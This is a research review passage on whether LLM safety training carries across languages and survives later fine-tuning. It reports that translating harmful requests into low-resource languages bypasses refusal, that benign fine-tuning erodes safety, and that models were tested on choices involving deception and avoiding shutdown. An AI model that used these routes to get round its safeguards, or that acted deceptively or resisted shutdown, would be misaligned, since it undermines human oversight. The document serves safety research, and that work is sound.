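A single direction summarizes the activity of many components, so two languages could share a direction without sharing all of those components. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied smaller units in the attention layers of Qwen3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they selected units that were among the most important for jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary ones. The selected units that English shared with each of several languages with less training data made up less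 than 0.3% of the total.

Switching off the shared units raised the rate of harmful answers in the other languages from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama, while switching off random units made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these languages depend strictly on safety machinery shared with English, but their figures suggest a weaker dependence. Switching off each language's full set of safety units raised harmful answers by 26 percentage points in Qwen and 37 in Llama, compared with 9 and 6 for the shared units. The comparison is rough because the full sets are larger and the averages include English, but much of the safety machinery still seems to lie outside the shared units.

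Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar mixture using sparse autoencoders on three chat models and eight languages. Languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, but the features that best predicted whether an answer would be harmful were in the late layers. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, safety features also pointed in similar directions to the features that identify the prompt's language. Intervening on safety features could change the language of the answer. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature stayed largely separate.

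This pattern resembles the routing changes in OLMoE as it learned new languages, when differences between languages grew mainly in the last layers. A model may recognize harm in much the same way across languages, then refuse through components that depend more on the language. However, Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five features of each kind at each layer, so they could easily have missed shared features just below the cutoff.

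### Carrying English safety training into other languages

The second prediction concerns training. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual base models on the English preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had used to make GPT-2 less toxic. They gave the models provocative prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each. The table shows the average percentage of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

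| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The smaller reductions in the larger models may be due to the training method. The researchers trained every weight in the two smallest models, but for the rest they used a version of LoRA, which updated less than 2% as many parameters.

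Their analysis of mGPT is especially useful because they examined its neurons before and after training. Of 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promoted toxic words and were active when the model continued English prompts. Some promoted related words in several languages. Before training, the same neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many other languages. English training reduced their activity in all 17 languages. To check that these neurons contributed to toxic output, the researchers directly lowered their activity in the model without this training, and average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

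For toxicity, the shared mechanism existed before safety training, and training mostly reduced its activity, which is good evidence for rerouting. But as with GPT-2, the task was easier than refusal, and we can learn little about where a refusal comes from by studying neurons that promote insults.

Li and colleagues also tested the third prediction. They took 200 prompts that existed in every language and, for each non-English version, found the English prompt with the most similar internal representation. The share of prompts matched to their own translation indicates how closely the model aligns that language with English. Across languages, this share had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. It fell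 most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English. The study can't separate the effect of pretraining data from that of similarity to English, because the languages most similar to English also tend to have more pretraining data.

Refusal appears to carry over between languages less reliably than reduced toxicity. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against malicious instructions had limited effects even in Chinese. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports that most attribute poor transfer to uneven coverage of languages in pretraining. In one of the studies, from 2023, translating English requests into low-resource languages got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 79% of cases, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

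Safety training can transfer better between languages when it targets the safety pathways they share. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that strengthening these pathways also made models safer in languages left out of the training. But models that give fewer harmful answers are not always better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, multilingual safety training reduced the safety gap between languages in the chat models where the gap was largest, but the training often made models refuse more of the harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Tests of transfer therefore need to include harmless prompts in every language as well as harmful ones.

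### Learning a new language after safety training

Developers also adapt chat models that have already had safety training. If refusal depends on concepts shared across languages, it might carry over to a new language, or training on that language might disrupt it. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, fine-tuned such models on Newari, a language of Nepal with little available text, and on two invented languages. The training data was harmless, but the models gave harmful answers more often afterward. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that the models learned to prioritize producing the new language over following their safety training.

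The new language may not be what weakens safety, though. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on ordinary English instructions can also weaken it. To isolate the effect of the language, researchers need a second copy of the same model trained on an equal amount of harmless English.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, though with languages the models already supported. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of an AI model, translated them into eight other languages, and trained separate copies of six small chat models on each version. The table shows the percentage of 440 harmful English requests that three of these models complied with.

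| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

In Gemma, English training alone produced about three-quarters of the increase that followed Hindi training. Without the English control, a researcher could have attributed the whole increase to Hindi. In Llama, English training accounted for only about a quarter, so the language probably mattered there. The drop in Qwen may just mean that training damaged the model, since Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests.

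The results also depended on the training settings. With smaller updates, Gemma's compliance rose to 44.1% after training in English, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi, so Portuguese and Hindi were no longer clearly worse than English. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, English training weakened safety more than Hindi training did. The table probably also overstates the typical effect of changing the language, because the researchers chose Portuguese and Hindi for this comparison after both had produced especially large increases in Gemma's compliance.

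The size of a model's internal change poorly predicted how much safety it lost. Hawkins and colleagues measured how much training changed the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, training in English produced the largest changes, yet the English-trained versions often had refusal rates closest to the original.

A language that is new to the model could have a different effect from any of these. The best test would be to train separate copies of one model on English, Newari and an invented language, with the same content and number of tokens. (In the translated data, each language had 1,000 examples, but the Hindi ones may have contained more tokens.) Even then, the model would make larger errors on the unfamiliar languages and so receive larger updates. Another control could use English text that the model predicts equally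 badly, such as descriptions of invented people and places. If that text weakened refusal just as much, the cause would be the size of the updates, not the new language.

### Whether the link to refusal is older than safety training

Most of these results are consistent with a common refusal mechanism that receives input from partly shared concepts of harm. They also fit the idea that safety training uses what the model learned in pretraining, at least for recognizing harm. But they don't show that the connection between harm and refusal existed before safety training.

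The equation from the beginning shows why. If we compare the refusal signals for Thai and English in a finished model, the strength of the connection cancels out:

$$\frac{r_{\text{Thai}}}{r_{\text{English}}}=\frac{w\,h_{\text{Thai}}}{w\,h_{\text{English}}}=\frac{h_{\text{Thai}}}{h_{\text{English}}}$$

The comparison depends on how well each language activates the concept of harm, and its result is the same whether $w$ was already large in the base model or was zero until safety training began. A connection created entirely by safety training would work in both Thai and English if it started from a concept they share. The same problem arises with shared grammar circuits in finished multilingual models, which could have formed in several ways.

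Measuring the connection requires a base model. Researchers could take a multilingual one that sometimes refuses, compute its refusal direction in English, and check whether removing that direction also stops its refusals in Thai. They could then give it safety training in English only and repeat the test at each checkpoint. If removing the original direction still stopped refusals in both languages, training would have strengthened an existing link. If refusal came to depend on a direction that had no effect in the base model, the link would be at least partly new, even though the base model already had the concept of harm.

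## Checking how well safety behavior persists, and whether more data helps

Whether safety training reroutes existing circuits or builds new ones doesn't determine how easily later training can undo it. There are examples of both fragile and durable behavior with both existing and new circuits. Rerouting does leave the machinery for harmful answers in place, so a little further training could send requests back to it, but this doesn't always happen.

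| Basis of the behavior | Easily lost in later training | Survives later training, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly existing circuits | Refusal in many chat models, after ordinary instruction training | Box tracking in Llama-7B, after training on arithmetic or conversations |
| New circuits or connections | Recall of newly taught concepts, after training on unrelated biographies | Low-level sound features in a speech model, after a complete switch of language |

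Refusal probably belongs in the top row, given how often base models already refuse, but the evidence is inconclusive. The examples come from different models, so they show that each combination is possible but not how common it is. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would trace refusal circuits in several models, give every model the same further training, and check whether those with rerouted circuits lost refusal sooner.

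### Wrappers, and how fast old abilities return

An early case for linking rerouting with fragility came from very small models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained networks mainly to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared exactly one more time than *a*, so a network could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

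Many networks kept the old ability and learned a small addition on top of it, which the researchers call a *wrapper*. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, a network went back to counting *a* and got worse at counting *b*. A simple classifier could also still detect the number of *a*'s from the network's internal activity.

They then trained the networks to count *a* again. If relearning takes $n_{\text{old}}$ steps and a comparison network without the old ability needs $n_{\text{new}}$, the saving is

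$$s=1-\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Networks that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for networks that had originally learned to count *b*. Networks that had practiced counting both letters in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

A test with small story-writing models gave a similar result. One model learned to write stories with plot twists and then learned to avoid them, until only 12% of its stories had one. A model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also used one in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the difference had disappeared.

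These results depend on fine-tuning with small updates. Jain and colleagues used learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. When they used the higher rate and the data lacked the *a*-plus-one shortcut, one network changed which letters it attended to. So wrappers are most likely when updates are small and an old ability almost solves the new task.

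### A language that a model forgot

A study of speech recognition suggests that quick relearning is not a reliable sign that the training in between was shallow. In *Lost but not erased* (August 2026), Plantinga, Moore and colleagues simulated what happens to children who lose their first language after international adoption. They trained a network on German speech for 8,400 updates, then switched it completely to French.

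The network's accuracy at predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, close to the 25.4% it scored with shuffled audio, which carries no useful information. The researchers got these figures by connecting the changing part of the network that processes sound to the original part that writes German, so a mismatch between the two could explain some of the drop. In French, the network ended up at 93.6%, almost the same as the 93.7% of a network trained only on French.

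When German training resumed, the network reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that knew only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from German itself rather than from having learned any earlier language. The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process sound, since the advantage shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues swapped those layers for the ones from a French-only network.

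The French training was substantial. It could change every weight, the learning rate never dropped, and the model ended up performing as well in French as a native model. Yet the old language still left a useful trace. So we can't conclude that safety training made only a small change just because an old behavior returns faster than a new one would develop.

The size of the saving may be more informative. It was 14% here and a third or more in the counting networks, as we'd expect if heavier retraining erases more. But the models, tasks and accuracy thresholds all differ, and we don't know how large a saving has to be before training counts as shallow.

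### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of alignment in general to how little alignment data there is compared with pretraining data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behavior *elasticity*.

Their theorem measures learning by data compression, in bits, as in the earlier estimate of dataset sizes. A dataset's compression rate is its compressed length divided by its original length, so better prediction means a lower rate. The theorem treats a model trained on several datasets as if it fitted all of them at once, with each dataset weighted by its size.

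Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small later dataset. Write $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be adjusted compression rates for the first two datasets. When $k$ is very large and $l$ very small, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Suppose pretraining used a million texts and alignment a thousand, so $k$ is 1,000. If a small amount of further training changes the measure for the pretraining texts by 0.00001, it changes the measure for the alignment texts by roughly 0.01. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

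The theorem ignores the order of training. Suppose the same harmful question appears in both datasets in proportion to their sizes, with an answer in the pretraining data and a refusal in the alignment data. A model that fitted the combined data would refuse about once in 1,001 attempts. Real chat models refuse most such questions, partly because alignment training came last.

The direction of the change is a more serious problem. The theorem states that both derivatives are positive, and the paper interprets this as both datasets becoming harder to compress. But it defines the adjusted rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so an increase would mean better compression. The formula in the proof also doesn't allow both derivatives to be positive. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the relative probabilities that the three datasets give to a continuation, each with an average of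 1. At $l=0$, the formula for dataset $j$ is

$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dl}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[x_j\left(\frac{x_3}{kx_1+x_2}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)\right]$$

Multiplying the version for $D_1$ by $k$ and adding the version for $D_2$ gives

$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}+\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\mathbb{E}[x_3]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[kx_1+x_2]}{k+1}=1-1=0$$

The two changes differ by a factor of $k$, but they go in opposite directions. In this model, later data that makes the pretraining texts harder to compress makes the alignment texts easier to compress, because unrelated text makes pretraining slightly less dominant. The theorem therefore can't show that models lose alignment $k$ times as fast as they lose pretraining.

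It also relies on the simplifying assumptions that the datasets are independent, that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, and that the model learns continuations perfectly up to a fixed length. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments don't depend on the proof. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Something similar happened when they trained models on negative film reviews and then positive ones, so the effect doesn't seem limited to training for good behavior.

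### Why ordinary training weakens refusal

As the multilingual experiments showed, harmless training data can also weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models extra safety training, using either 256 or 10,000 examples. All the resulting models refused every harmful request in a test set. The researchers then fine-tuned them on a small set of ordinary instructions and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

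| Model | After 256 safety examples | After 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4 | 67.5 |

About 40 times as many safety examples gave Llama some protection and Qwen very little.

To see what had changed inside Llama, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens. At each layer, they took the score of the strongest refusal word, $R$, and subtracted the score of the strongest compliance word, $C$:

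$$m=R-C$$

After the ordinary training, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so $m$ no longer became positive. The model evidently still produced a refusal signal that no longer determined the answer. Just ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, which also suggests that much of the mechanism had survived.

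The researchers also claim to have located the change in the final layer. When they copied that layer's activity from the model before ordinary training into the model after it, they restored 96.9% of the original margin. But the final layer's activity is converted almost directly into word scores, so copying it would restore most of the answer wherever the change had occurred. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying activity there restored less, which suggests that later layers override the refusal signal.

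The kind of later training matters too. When the researchers used LoRA to train Llama on the same ordinary instructions, it answered only 24.5% of harmful requests if its earlier safety training had used 256 examples, and 11.0% if it had used 10,000. The safety-trained models and their circuits were the same as before, so fragility depends on how later training changes the weights as well as on the circuit. LoRA's protection weakened as the amount of ordinary training grew.

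Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked at how the variety of the safety data affects persistence. Each step of supervised training raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of whatever else the model would have written. If all of a model's safe answers begin the same way, the lowering falls on a single token. In a simplified version of their theory, the resulting pull on safety is

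$$F=-s\sum_i q_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i r_i^2$$

Here $s$ is the probability of a safe answer, $q_i$ is the share of safe answers that continue with token $i$, and $r_i$ is the corresponding share of unsafe answers. A negative $F$ pulls the model away from safety. If $s$ is 0.9, the first term is −0.9 when every safe answer has the same opening and −0.225 when four openings are equally common.

To test this, the researchers trained models on four safety datasets, ranging from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower data lost their safety behavior faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. In a separate experiment, models given longer safety training still returned quickly to their original level of safety. The theory covers only supervised training on limited data, and the researchers couldn't measure the forces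 directly in full-sized models.

More safety data can also have a lasting effect inside a model even if its safe behavior does not last. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to its original level and retrained them on the first safety dataset. The longer a model's original safety training had lasted, the faster it relearned. Models that had seemingly recovered from harmful training also relearned the misbehavior more quickly.

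### Safe answers with the same number of examples

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, kept the amount of safety data fixed and varied the answers to harmful requests. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests were either stock refusals or explanations of why the particular request was harmful. Then they trained each model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that led to a harmful answer.

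| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Explanations, before | Explanations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Models trained on explanations were safer than those trained on stock refusals both before and after further training, but part of their later advantage comes from having started safer. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with explanations and 26 with stock refusals, and in Mistral by 60 and 63. Only Llama showed a large difference, with increases of 26 and 38 points. Explanations preserved a larger fraction of safe answers in all three models, but none of the models stayed safe.

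A further measurement suggests why stock refusals might be easier to overwrite. The researchers calculated how strongly each kind of answer would push on the weights of the model's output layer at the start of training. The push was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 7.3 for explanations, which were much closer to what the model could already write. If that is why the explanations lasted longer, behavior that draws more on existing abilities can be more durable, contrary to the inference from "rerouted" to "easily lost". However, the explanations were also longer and more varied, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate these causes.

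### Putting safety into pretraining

Developers can also add safety data much earlier and in much larger amounts. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote harmful web pages to add explanations and context, which produced 100 billion tokens, as many as Swallow's continued pretraining used on mostly Japanese text. They also added refusal dialogues and moral lessons, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag.

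After pretraining, the standard and safety-pretrained models received the same kind of safety training, and both seemed safe. After mathematics training, the standard model's rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's barely rose. The rate was 8.4% with the full method, which can use the tag to steer the model away from unsafe text as it writes.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding each kind of data in turn, without the tag.

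| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Web text with harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text made the outcome worse, so starting from safe data isn't enough. Explanations, refusals and moral lessons each helped, but each also added training text about safety, so the larger amount of that text could also explain the gains.

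Maini and colleagues tested timing by comparing models that saw the tag during pretraining with models that saw it only during fine-tuning. After mathematics training, the first group gave harmful answers about 8% of the time and the second about 30%. This favors early training, but the models trained early presumably also saw far more tagged text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of volume.

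In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) test the effect of content more cleanly. They invented a world of medical compounds and their effects, in which the only unsafe task is to name a compound that causes a given harm. They trained one small model on data with no examples of this task, and another on the same data with a short safety judgment after each passage. After further training on harmless data, the first model completed 43.2% of unsafe requests and the second 2.2%. A third model, trained on data in which the researchers had rewritten the unsafe examples as warnings, completed 62.0%.

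The first model could work out the unsafe answers by reversing harmless facts about side effects, which explains why filtering failed. The safety judgments helped a lot with the same medical data and timing. But the second model was also trained to make these judgments after pretraining and could use them to stop itself while answering. The benefit may come from this checking rather than from anything that pretraining alone made durable.

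### Documents about how AI systems behave

Refusal is only one kind of safe behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on documents about AI systems influences a model's choices involving deception, power and avoiding shutdown. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of those tokens.

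The base model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios without the documents and 9% with them. On questions from textbooks that the researchers hadn't used to create documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Both models then went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in its supervised stage. Afterward, with a prompt telling the model to behave well, the rates were 34% for the model trained without the documents and 9% for the one trained with them.

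This is good evidence that the effect of pretraining documents can last through ordinary post-training. The test of persistence was fairly mild, though. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety data in post-training mostly concerned toxic and dangerous requests, so it had little to do with the choices they measured. The direction of the effect can also reverse. In another model, documents about AI systems behaving badly raised misalignment before post-training, but after post-training that model was better aligned than the one trained without added documents.

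They also report that most of the benefit remains when the documents appear only in the last tenth of base-model training.

The OpenAI experiment described earlier used about 340 million tokens from the same collection and found no clear effect on agent tasks. On questions close to the documents, the gap between models trained on good and bad documents tended to shrink as reasoning training continued. On the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model whether or not the AI systems in them behaved well.

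The difference may be due to the amount of data, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents and OpenAI used 340 million. But only about 500 million of Tice and colleagues' tokens came in the last stage of base-model training. If their runs with late documents alone used a similar amount, volume would be a poor explanation. OpenAI's model also went through reasoning training with reinforcement learning, and its tests included long agent tasks as well as choices between two options. OpenAI lists too little data, the wrong kind of document and the wrong point in training as possible causes.

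### Volume, timing and content

Adding more safety data during ordinary post-training has a weak and inconsistent effect on how well safety behavior persists. Going from 256 to 10,000 examples helped Llama more than Qwen, and training longer on the same data didn't stop safety from declining. Far larger amounts may work better, but the experiments that used billions of tokens also introduced the data earlier in training.

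The evidence on timing is mixed. Tags worked much better in pretraining than in fine-tuning, but documents added late gave most of the benefit of documents added throughout pretraining. Both results could be true if it matters that safety training happens alongside general text, before the model becomes an assistant, but not how early it happens. Nobody has shown this with equal amounts of data.

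The best-controlled evidence is for the effect of content. Varied or explanatory answers lasted somewhat better than stock refusals, and safety judgments made a large difference in the invented medical world even though the underlying facts stayed the same. In the Claude experiments, a small set of ethical advice matched much larger sets of test-like scenarios, which also fits, though these experiments measured breadth more than persistence.

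To separate the three explanations, researchers could train copies of a model on 500 million or 5 billion tokens from one set of safety documents. Some copies would get the documents throughout pretraining, some near its end and some afterward, and a matching group would get only stock refusals. Every copy would then get the same mathematics training. The researchers could also trace each model's refusal circuit before and after that training to check whether new circuits last longer than rerouted ones.
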